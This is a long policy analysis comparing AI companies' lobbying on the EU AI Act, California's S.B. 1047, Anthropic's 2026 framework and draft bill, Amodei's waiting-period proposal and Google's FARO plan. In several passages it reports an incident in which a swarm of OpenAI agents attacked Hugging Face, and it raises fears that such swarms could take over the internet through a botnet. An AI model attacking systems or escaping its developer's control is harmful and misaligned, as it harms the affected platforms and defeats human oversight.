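The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as government "social scoring", and classed others as high-risk, including AI for hiring and education. A high-risk system had to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before anyone could sell it. The provider could often do this check itself.

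This design left out models like GPT-3, which have no single purpose. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed rules for general-purpose AI. They were lighter than the rules for high-risk systems and still relied on the provider's internal checks.

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, reported that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and raised concerns that the E.U.'s draft AI law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September the company sent a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it conceded that customers could put the model to high-risk uses.

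The white paper asked for four changes:

1. The French draft exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the provider had reason to think people might misuse the system anyway. OpenAI wanted to replace that exception with a duty to assess misuse periodically and take reasonable steps against it.
2. A draft in the European Parliament classed AI as high-risk if its text could pass for a person's. OpenAI wanted to drop this and rely on a separate duty to disclose that content is AI-generated.
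3. A substantial change to a high-risk system required a new assessment. OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made for safety, unless the provider later had reason to think they did harm.
4. OpenAI wanted the categories for hiring and education to cover decisions about people, but not help with drafting a job advertisement or exam questions.

OpenAI gave a reason for each request, and some were good. Under the French exception, a provider that studied how people might abuse its model would lose the exemption because of what it learned, so it would have a reason not to study the risks. Requiring a company to wait for a new assessment before fixing a safety problem would also have been counterproductive. The second request more plainly served OpenAI's interests, since much of what GPT-3 did was write text that could pass for a person's.

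By June 2023 the Parliament had dropped the text-generation clause and adopted a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", its term for powerful models trained on large amounts of data. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when legislators wanted to make them a legal minimum. The white paper doesn't fully support him, because OpenAI offered to make its misuse assessments and mitigation conditions of its exemption. Those conditions were still much weaker than the high-risk rules. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views, that it had supported the new foundation model category, and that the draft had changed a great deal since 2022.

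OpenAI wrote the white paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman called for licensing. The paper was about GPT-3, which is weaker than GPT-4, and Altman later said that even GPT-4 needed no license. A company can consistently hold that GPT-3 is not high-risk and that some future model will need a government's permission.

Altman's remarks in May 2023 are harder to defend. Within weeks of asking Congress to require licenses, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. He soon withdrew the threat. The Act's requirements were broader than the license he had proposed, but they gave officials less control over model releases.

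### Microsoft and Google in Brussels

Most of the evidence about the other companies comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on the EU. The group obtained internal documents through freedom of information requests. Its judgments are hostile to the companies, but it quotes their papers directly.

Google argued in a July 2022 paper that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that their providers would find some of the EU AI Act's rules "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" (quoted in Schyns, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, 2023). It wanted companies that adapted a model to a high-risk use to comply instead. That autumn Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, that it saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI. The software group BSA and other trade associations also asked for general-purpose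 AI to be left out, in BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022). The US government took a similar position in unofficial comments, warning that a supplier may know little about where and how customers use its system (described in Open Future, *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers*, 2022).

This is a fair point about hiring software, where the risk depends on how an employer uses it. It is weaker for a model that can help design a pathogen, because the developer can test for that ability before the model has any customers.

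In May 2023, Microsoft proposed licensing frontier models, which would regulate the technology itself. Two months earlier, it had told the European Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes cited in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Microsoft may have changed its mind that spring, but its later requests in Brussels suggest it did so only partly.

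From June 2023 the Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text. The Parliament wanted developers of foundation models to show regulators how they had dealt with foreseeable risks, and to involve independent experts. Microsoft welcomed the Parliament's approach as more targeted than the Council's. With the stated aim of "feasible requirements", it also asked the negotiators to remove the references to independent experts and to exempt foundation models that their developers had not put on the market.

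In Washington that September, Smith told the Senate that highly capable models might need extensive testing by both internal and outside experts before release. Microsoft can point out that the Parliament's draft covered all foundation models, including small ones, while the license was for a handful of the most capable. But Microsoft could have asked to require outside experts only for that handful, and Corporate Europe Observatory quotes only its request to remove them.

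The exemption for unreleased models is easier to reconcile with Microsoft's position, since Smith wanted a license mainly for deployment. But it conflicts with his suggestion that developers notify a regulator of large training runs, because the regulator could do little with the notice if it had no authority over unreleased models.

In Brussels, Google asked for rules on "only the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". That would have exempted even a frontier model until someone used it for a purpose on the high-risk list. The request was consistent with Google's earlier position. It had not asked for a license, and in June 2023 it told the US Commerce Department that it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, with technical help from a central agency.

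Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society groups, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count. Meta sent member states a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions. Like the American companies, Germany, France and Italy opposed tighter rules for foundation models. In November 2023 they refused to accept them, and talks stalled, as Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) describes. France hoped that Mistral AI, a start-up founded that year, would become a European rival to OpenAI.

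The negotiators reached a deal in December. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says the negotiators severely weakened most binding duties on general-purpose AI and left important safeguards to a voluntary code of practice. The Act nonetheless requires developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or recall a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

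### S.B. 1047 and its duties

California's S.B. 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was closer to the companies' own proposals than the AI Act was. It dealt with catastrophic risks from a few very large models, whereas the AI Act also covered ordinary business software.

The bill would have required a developer to protect such a model against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol before training it. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure costing at least $500 million. The bill prohibited release if the risk of this was unreasonable. The developer would judge this itself, though the state's attorney general could sue. Outside auditors would check compliance every year, and employees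 who reported problems would have legal protection.

Operators of large computing clusters had to identify any customer that rented enough computing power to train a covered model, ask about the customer's business purpose, keep records, and be able to shut down the customer's computing. These duties resembled the customer checks and safety brakes in Microsoft's 2023 plan, but operators did not need a license.

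The bill defined a cluster as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. With chips that each do 10¹⁵, that means:

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips

Microsoft had based its case for licensing data centers on a supercomputer in Iowa, which had about 10,000 chips and would have been far too small.

### The letters, the amendments and the veto

In a June 2024 letter, Meta objected to the duties themselves, arguing that developers should not answer for what others did with their models and that the threat of liability would discourage them from releasing open-weight ones. Google also sent Wiener its objections, and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress campaigned against the bill. Neither Google nor Meta had asked for licensing, so their opposition did not contradict an earlier proposal of their own.

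Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. The company accepted state action but objected to state officials enforcing detailed safety rules before any harm had occurred, in a field where nobody yet knew the best practices. It preferred to let developers write their own protocols and to hold them liable if a catastrophe followed and the protocol had been inadequate. It also asked the legislature to drop the planned state agency for frontier models and the customer checks by cluster operators, which it thought duplicated federal requirements.

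Legislators accepted much of this in August. They removed the new agency but kept a smaller board to update the thresholds and issue guidance. They replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. They kept the duties of cluster operators. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor safety practices unless they had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. On August 21 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain.

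OpenAI opposed the amended bill the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize any provision of the bill, and that leaving California would not exempt a company because the law would apply to anyone doing business in the state. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that it was being considered.

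Kwon's letter objected to state action, which was consistent with Altman's 2023 request for a federal or international agency. But OpenAI was opposing binding state rules while supporting a voluntary federal program. In July 2024 it had endorsed a Senate bill to give the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, a permanent legal basis. The institute tested models only if developers agreed, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed agreements with it that August. OpenAI did not ask Congress to enact S.B. 1047's duties nationally, or the license Altman had described.

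Kwon could have defended OpenAI better by arguing that 2024 was too soon, since Altman had wanted licensing to start only as AI approached AGI. Even that argument would not have been entirely convincing, because the bill's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold was above the computation thought to have gone into GPT-4, so the bill was aimed mainly at later models.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He rejected the argument that California should leave the subject to Congress, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted. He objected to the bill's threshold because covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for not considering whether a model was used in a risky setting. His criticism would apply equally to any license that relies on a compute threshold,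 including the first stage of Microsoft's.

### The March 2025 submissions

In early 2025, the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic responded in March, and none proposed requiring a license to develop or release a model.

OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government. Participating companies would get access to government expertise on security and be exempt from state rules on frontier models. OpenAI argued that the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures would burden American developers but not their Chinese competitors. Google also asked for federal law to preempt state rules on frontier models, and it wanted developers not to be held responsible for misuse by customers.

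In 2023, Altman offered to accept a regulator that could put his company out of business. OpenAI later asked to be free of binding state rules in return for cooperation it could withdraw. Its June 2026 blueprint also asked for preemption, but in exchange for mandatory duties.

Anthropic did not ask for preemption. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build the capacity to test any powerful model, domestic or foreign, for national security risks. It also wanted tighter export controls, under which more foreign buyers of advanced chips would need an American license. That requirement would apply to Nvidia and its customers, not to AI developers.

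### Offers and conduct compared

| Company and text | What it had offered by then | What it did | Inconsistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Senate framework | Licenses for frontier models and data centers | Supported the framework and asked to add data centers | No |
| OpenAI, EU AI Act (2022) | No license yet | Asked to keep GPT-3 and similar systems out of the high-risk class | No |
| Microsoft, EU AI Act (2023) | A model license, with outside testing before release | Asked to remove independent experts and exempt unreleased models | Yes on experts, partly on unreleased models |
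| Google, EU AI Act and S.B. 1047 | Regulation through existing agencies | Sought narrower duties in Europe and objected to the California bill | No |
| Anthropic, S.B. 1047 | No license | Asked for weaker enforcement, then cautiously favored the amended bill | No |
| OpenAI, S.B. 1047 | A federal or global license, required tests and independent audits | Opposed the bill and called for federal policy | Partly |
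| OpenAI, March 2025 | The same | Asked for voluntary cooperation and preemption | Yes |

OpenAI's opposition to S.B. 1047 counts only partly against the company, because a state could not have created the national or global agency Altman wanted. That limit did not apply in March 2025, when the federal government was asking what to do. OpenAI could have proposed a narrow license for the most powerful models and still asked for relief from state law. The administration would probably have refused, since it had already revoked Biden's AI order and made clear that it wanted fewer rules, which explains why OpenAI saw little to gain by asking. It also means that OpenAI's support for licensing lasted only while the people in power favored it.

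## Anthropic's 2026 framework and its draft bill

In 2024 Anthropic objected to letting California officials enforce detailed safety rules before a model had caused any harm. By June 2026 it wanted the US government to have legal authority to "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models. The company explained in its announcement, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that it had supported state laws that make developers publish their safety practices, but now thought models such as Mythos were improving too fast for transparency to be enough.

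Anthropic (2026) set out the details in the 19-page *Advanced AI Framework*. The first part lists duties for developers. In the second, Anthropic asks governments to prepare for biological attacks and cyberattacks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and patching software faster. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had based on the framework. The power to block is much weaker in the bill than in the framework.

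### Who would have to comply

Anthropic would apply the rules to companies that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold matches the one in the EU's AI Act and is a tenth of the one in S.B. 1047. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic thinks a capability threshold may make sense later, because dangerous models may eventually need less computation.

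Three invented companies show how the test works.

| Company | Largest training run | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Do the rules apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $20 billion | $15 billion | Yes |
| Smaller lab | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $200 million | $600 million | No, because it meets neither financial test |
| Cloud operator | None above 10²⁵ FLOP | $30 billion from renting out chips | $2 billion | No, because it develops no model above the compute threshold |

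The smaller lab has used three times the threshold amount of computation, but it is $300 million below the revenue threshold and $400 million below the threshold for research spending, and the framework doesn't add revenue and spending together. At $2 per chip-hour, the price assumed earlier, the training run would cost about $42 million, or 7 percent of the lab's research budget. The lab could train several such models a year and still have no obligations to the government under the framework. It would not have to test whether any of them could help someone design a pathogen.

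The exemption spares smaller companies the cost of evaluators and regular reports. It is safe only as long as nobody but very large developers can train dangerous models.

The cloud operator is exempt no matter how much it earns. If the smaller lab rented its chips from this operator, neither company would have any duties, and the government might never learn about the training run.

Anthropic's framework does almost nothing about data centers. It would not license them or require their operators to check customers or report large training runs. A developer covered by the rules would have to protect its "training and inference infrastructure", so a lab that rents chips would probably write security requirements into its contract with the data center operator. Google, which develops models and runs its own data centers, would have to secure those sites as a developer. Outside parties with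 privileged access to a model that they could misuse would also need good security. Anthropic's example is access to a version with its safeguards removed, which fits an outside tester better than a company that rents out machines.

### The developers' duties

The framework concerns four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three. A developer would have to:

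- publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it evaluates these risks, name the executive responsible for it, and certify its compliance every year;
- publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the models it offers to others and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally;
- publish test results in a "system card" when it releases a model to the general public that is materially more capable, or has materially weaker safeguards, than its earlier ones;
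- report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days of discovering them;
- regularly engage at least one independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment;
- run a security program against both outside attackers and its own staff, and test its defenses.

Developers could redact trade secrets and security details from public documents, but would have to note what kind of material they removed. Anthropic wants a reader of the public risk report to be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. The evaluator would help enforce this standard by reading the unredacted report and judging whether the redactions were appropriate.

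The evaluator would also get access to the developer's most capable models and could question the developer about them. It would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer about how dangerous the models are. It could generally publish what it liked, except for confidential information.

Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not exist yet. It suggests that governments write standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. The framework proposes no other license, so it would not require AI companies to have one.

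Anthropic also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers hire the least demanding evaluators. An agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. These measures would avoid the conflict of interest that distorted credit ratings before the financial crisis, but Anthropic only suggests them.

Anthropic does not specify that an evaluator must examine a new model before customers can use it, so a developer could release one between reviews. For example, a developer that publishes a risk report in January and releases a stronger model in February must publish a system card with the release, but its next risk report is not due until July. Congress could require an evaluation before release.

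### Four violations that would let an agency act

Anthropic recommends the duties outright, along with fines that grow with a company's global revenue. It is more tentative about the power to block, for which it presents "possible approaches". Lawmakers could combine these, or start with something lighter and strengthen it as models improve.

In the main design, an agency would review the system cards, risk reports and outside evaluations, and could act if it found one of four violations:

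1. The developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

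The agency could then seek fines or bar the developer from deploying more models until it had corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict models already in use.

Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency's power. Lawmakers could require it to sue for any remedy instead of imposing one directly. If a catastrophe were imminent, it might issue a provisional order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer could challenge the agency in an expedited court review. Under what Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk.

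Under this system, a developer can train or release a model without anyone's consent, so the system does not amount to licensing. However, a ban on further releases after a violation would work much like a suspended license.

With cabined discretion, Anthropic's agency could stop a model but could not rely on its own tests to do so, which is almost the reverse of OpenAI's June blueprint, in which government experts test a model but cannot stop it. In the earlier example of a model that can help someone design a pathogen, the agency would have grounds to act if the outside evaluator reported a significant risk despite the safeguards. If the evaluator missed the danger and government scientists found it, the agency would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access, so it could not act if a competent evaluator had made an honest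 mistake.

The restriction would make it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons. It would also make the choice of evaluator one of the most important decisions in the plan.

### The draft bill of October 2026

Politico published the confidential draft bill on October 16, while Anthropic was circulating it in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

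Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. The labs they examined could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce, which could then petition a federal court to block the model. No other agency or official could suspend the model.

The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

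| Clause | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' qualifications | Published standards, with ratings or licensing as options | Registration with Commerce; evaluators certify themselves |
| Evaluators' pay | No financial interest in the developer; government or pooled funding suggested | The lab may pay if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Urgent reports | The developer reports critical incidents within 15 days | The evaluator reports an imminent risk within 72 hours |
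| Grounds for blocking | Any of the four violations | A foreseeable and imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold |
| Who decides | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal court at Commerce's request |
| Effect of an evaluator's warning | It gives the agency grounds to act | The court owes it no deference, and Commerce must make a separate case |
| State law | Congress preempts it only by passing a law at least as strong as the framework, and only for specific functions | The bill preempts state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |
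| Later changes | An agency reviews who must comply each year and may update its guidance | Commerce may not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |

Anthropic had already listed court enforcement as an option in June, and it had recommended California's definition of catastrophic risk, the source of the $1 billion and 50-person figures. But in June it treated imminent danger as a reason to let the agency act before a court had ruled, and in October it made imminent danger a requirement for blocking a model at all.

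The requirement that harm be imminent could decide the pathogen case. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model would really help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody is known to be trying to make one. The possible harm is far above the threshold, yet a court might not call it imminent. By the time officials identify a particular plot, the model may have been in use for months. Under the June proposal, the evaluator's finding of a significant risk would have been enough for the agency to begin.

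The draft bill also attached much weaker consequences to procedural violations. Under the framework, a developer that skipped its evaluation could lose the right to release further models, but a missing evaluation alone would not meet the draft's narrow test for blocking a model.

The preemption clause is the hardest to reconcile with the framework. Anthropic had written that Congress should not override state law unless it passed a federal regime that met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. The draft's rules for evaluators and its power to block were both weaker than those measures, so the draft did not meet Anthropic's own condition for overriding state law.

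The draft improved on the framework in one respect, by requiring evaluators to warn the government within three days. Hashim also credits it with good provisions on company security and with ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research.

### The objections and the promised revision

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July that sets standards for evaluators and requires them to hold licenses. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, argued that without such a requirement auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Even an honest evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on its findings has a reason to please a client who can hire someone else next year.

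Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had given OpenAI's spring policy paper a mixed review, said this draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. Because the bill would also take power from the states, he thought it would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than under existing law.

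Under the draft, any stricter standard would have needed another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, objected that if Congress preempts state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can adapt.

Anthropic at first defended the text. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A fuller reply came from Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices that had asked what it would look like. Cimino listed four main criticisms. His replies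 to three of them were:

- On preemption, he promised a revision. It would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He added that the draft already preserved state liability law, and that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that constrained neither state nor federal regulation.
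- On blocking, he wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but also to guard against abuse of a substantial power. He agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".
- On the damage and casualty figures, he noted that they came from California law, and said it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

Only the first of these was a definite promise to change the text. Cimino said that Anthropic would continue to discuss the other two.

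He compared the blocking power with how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that under workplace safety law the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer, so the comparison supports a faster procedure. He also thought the comparison understated the danger, since the harm from a workplace accident is limited and the harm from losing control of an advanced AI might not be. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward.

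Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse, since the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two of its models that summer. Hashim saw the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. But the June framework already contained a better protection, a provisional order that expires unless a court upholds it. Such an order would stop a dangerous model at once, and an official who acted out of spite would soon have to defend the decision before a judge.

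Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the subject on December 7, after Bullock wrote that the company should now answer for its actions as well as its arguments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports him saying that congressional offices had requested the text, that it was not a formal bill, and that he had not read it. A longer Chinese account, 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), lists two mistakes for which he took responsibility: his team had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and the preemption clause was too broad.

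He contrasted this with S.B. 1047, for which he said he had personally drafted alternative structures, written most of Anthropic's letter to the legislature and called the governor. He wrote that he would have read every word of the federal text twice if it had been a serious attempt to pass a law. This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on the text's policies.

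Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had pushed in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts for laws stronger than California's S.B. 53. The draft's preemption clause could have overridden much of what such laws require.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Between the framework and the leak, Amodei began asking for more than either document contained. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

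Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

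The incident also exposes a weakness in the June framework. Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI might not have had to report it, unless the agents had also deceived the company in a way that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as some bank supervisors have, so they could watch how a company trains its models as well as test the results. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law might otherwise forbid coordination. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian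 ones. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the deal he had in mind for China would require safety testing before release and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

When Cimino defended the draft bill in October, he said these ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. Six weeks later, on November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would make risk assessments and embedded evaluators mandatory, and would require government agencies, or outside organizations they license, to test frontier models.

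Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block a model's commercial release, and its training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He asked for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This power is much broader than the one in the October draft. Like a training license, it could stop a project before there was a finished model, but the government would have to intervene because the developer would not need to apply for permission.

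### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's most specific proposal was a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after a lab finished training a significantly more capable model, nobody could use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, though the lab's researchers could keep using the previous model for that work. A qualified agency could make the period much longer.

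Amodei wanted such a rule because AI companies already use AI in so many ways. He considered it dangerous to let models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding, but he did not object to models that write code for filtering training data, which labs have used for years. A waiting period would not require an exact line between the two, but someone would still have to distinguish capability research from safety research and ordinary product work. Evaluators embedded in the company could check this.

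As an experiment, Anthropic committed not to use a new frontier model for capability research during the model's first 14 days. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and finds it hopelessly inadequate. Amodei said the period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic had also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

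Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomed the idea but estimated that it would delay AI progress only slightly. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait would delay them by two and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued.

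Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies can use for AI research, and thinks the best course is to pause that research and negotiate with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Gould and Bostock (2026) reached a similar result for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. They say the delay is short because the lab's previous model is only slightly worse than the one it has to set aside.

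In September Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. Gould and Bostock estimate that each day of a 60-day wait adds about 2.1 days of delay. At that rate, gaining one year would require a wait of about 174 days, nearly twice the longest Amodei suggested as a starting point.

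## Google's plan for an industry-funded regulator

When OpenAI and Microsoft asked for a licensing agency in 2023, Google argued that the United States could regulate AI through its existing agencies. In June 2026, Google proposed a new regulator for frontier models, which AI companies would fund and help govern. Less than three weeks later, Demis Hassabis, who heads the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a stricter version of the proposal under his own name.

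### The 2023 plan for existing agencies

In May 2023, Google's *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence* proposed leaving AI regulation to the agencies that already supervised each industry. These agencies would explain how their existing powers applied to AI and report where they lacked the staff or skills to use them. Google also accepted some binding duties. Companies with high-risk systems would document the known risks, have independent experts assess them (the experts could be the company's own employees), and face penalties if they broke the rules. But a system's intended use determined whether it was high-risk, so a powerful model with no particular purpose would not have qualified.

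A month later Google described this to the Commerce Department as a "hub-and-spoke approach", with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as the hub, advising the regulators of banking, health care and other fields. Google preferred this to a "Department of AI", according to Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar* (2023). Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, was less firm in an interview, saying he was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would license large language models. In *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (2024), Walker returned to the original position, arguing that America has no Department of Engines and should "make every agency an AI agency".

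The weak part of this plan was its hub, NIST, which writes standards that companies may ignore. The Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* pointed out that NIST would need new powers from Congress to enforce them. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on Google's AI Principles* accepted the hub-and-spoke design on the condition that the hub was a real regulator.

### The Frontier AI Regulatory Organization

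Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) keeps the 2023 approach for chatbots and other widely used products, and adds a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, for the most advanced models. The FARO would be a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces the industry's rules under government supervision. Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as supervisor. The board would be made up of independent directors and company representatives, but Google does not give the proportions. Because companies would fund it, the FARO could pay market salaries. Some of its staff could hold security clearances.

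The FARO would keep a set of standards and benchmarks for building, testing and deploying frontier models. Google hopes other countries will accept the FARO's verification of a model without repeating the work.

A company would become a member of the FARO once it had developed a frontier model. Google would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it considers this a poor measure of risk and wants NIST or the FARO to quickly replace it with a capability threshold. Anthropic's framework sets a compute threshold a tenth as high but exempts companies that fall below its financial thresholds. A lab that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, earned $200 million a year and spent $600 million on research would belong to the FARO but have no duties under Anthropic's framework.

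Google's capability threshold would cover help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It leaves out loss of control, which both OpenAI and Anthropic include among the most severe risks. A month after Google's paper, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was a loss-of-control failure.

Google names several precedents, including state bar associations, the American Medical Association, the body that sets reliability standards for the power grid, and FINRA, which supervises brokers. Their powers differ greatly. FINRA can bar brokers from the industry, while doctors can practice without joining the American Medical Association. The FARO's power would depend on which of these precedents Congress copied.

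### What a developer would have to do

In the first phase, before anyone has agreed on technical standards, a developer would have four main tasks:

1. It publishes a safety framework with risk thresholds, matching safeguards, security for unreleased models and a plan for incidents, and follows it.
2. It hires an independent auditor every year to check whether it kept to that framework.
3. Before it releases a "materially new" frontier model, it attests to the FARO that it followed the framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.
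4. It gives the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive national security fields, in line with the White House's voluntary June order.

Google is unclear about how much of this the law would require. Membership sounds automatic, and Google refers to audit "requirements" but also writes that labs "could" hire auditors. Walker (2026) called the audits "independent, voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, the post that introduced the plan. The white paper contains no penalty for a developer that skips an audit, refuses to attest or attests falsely.

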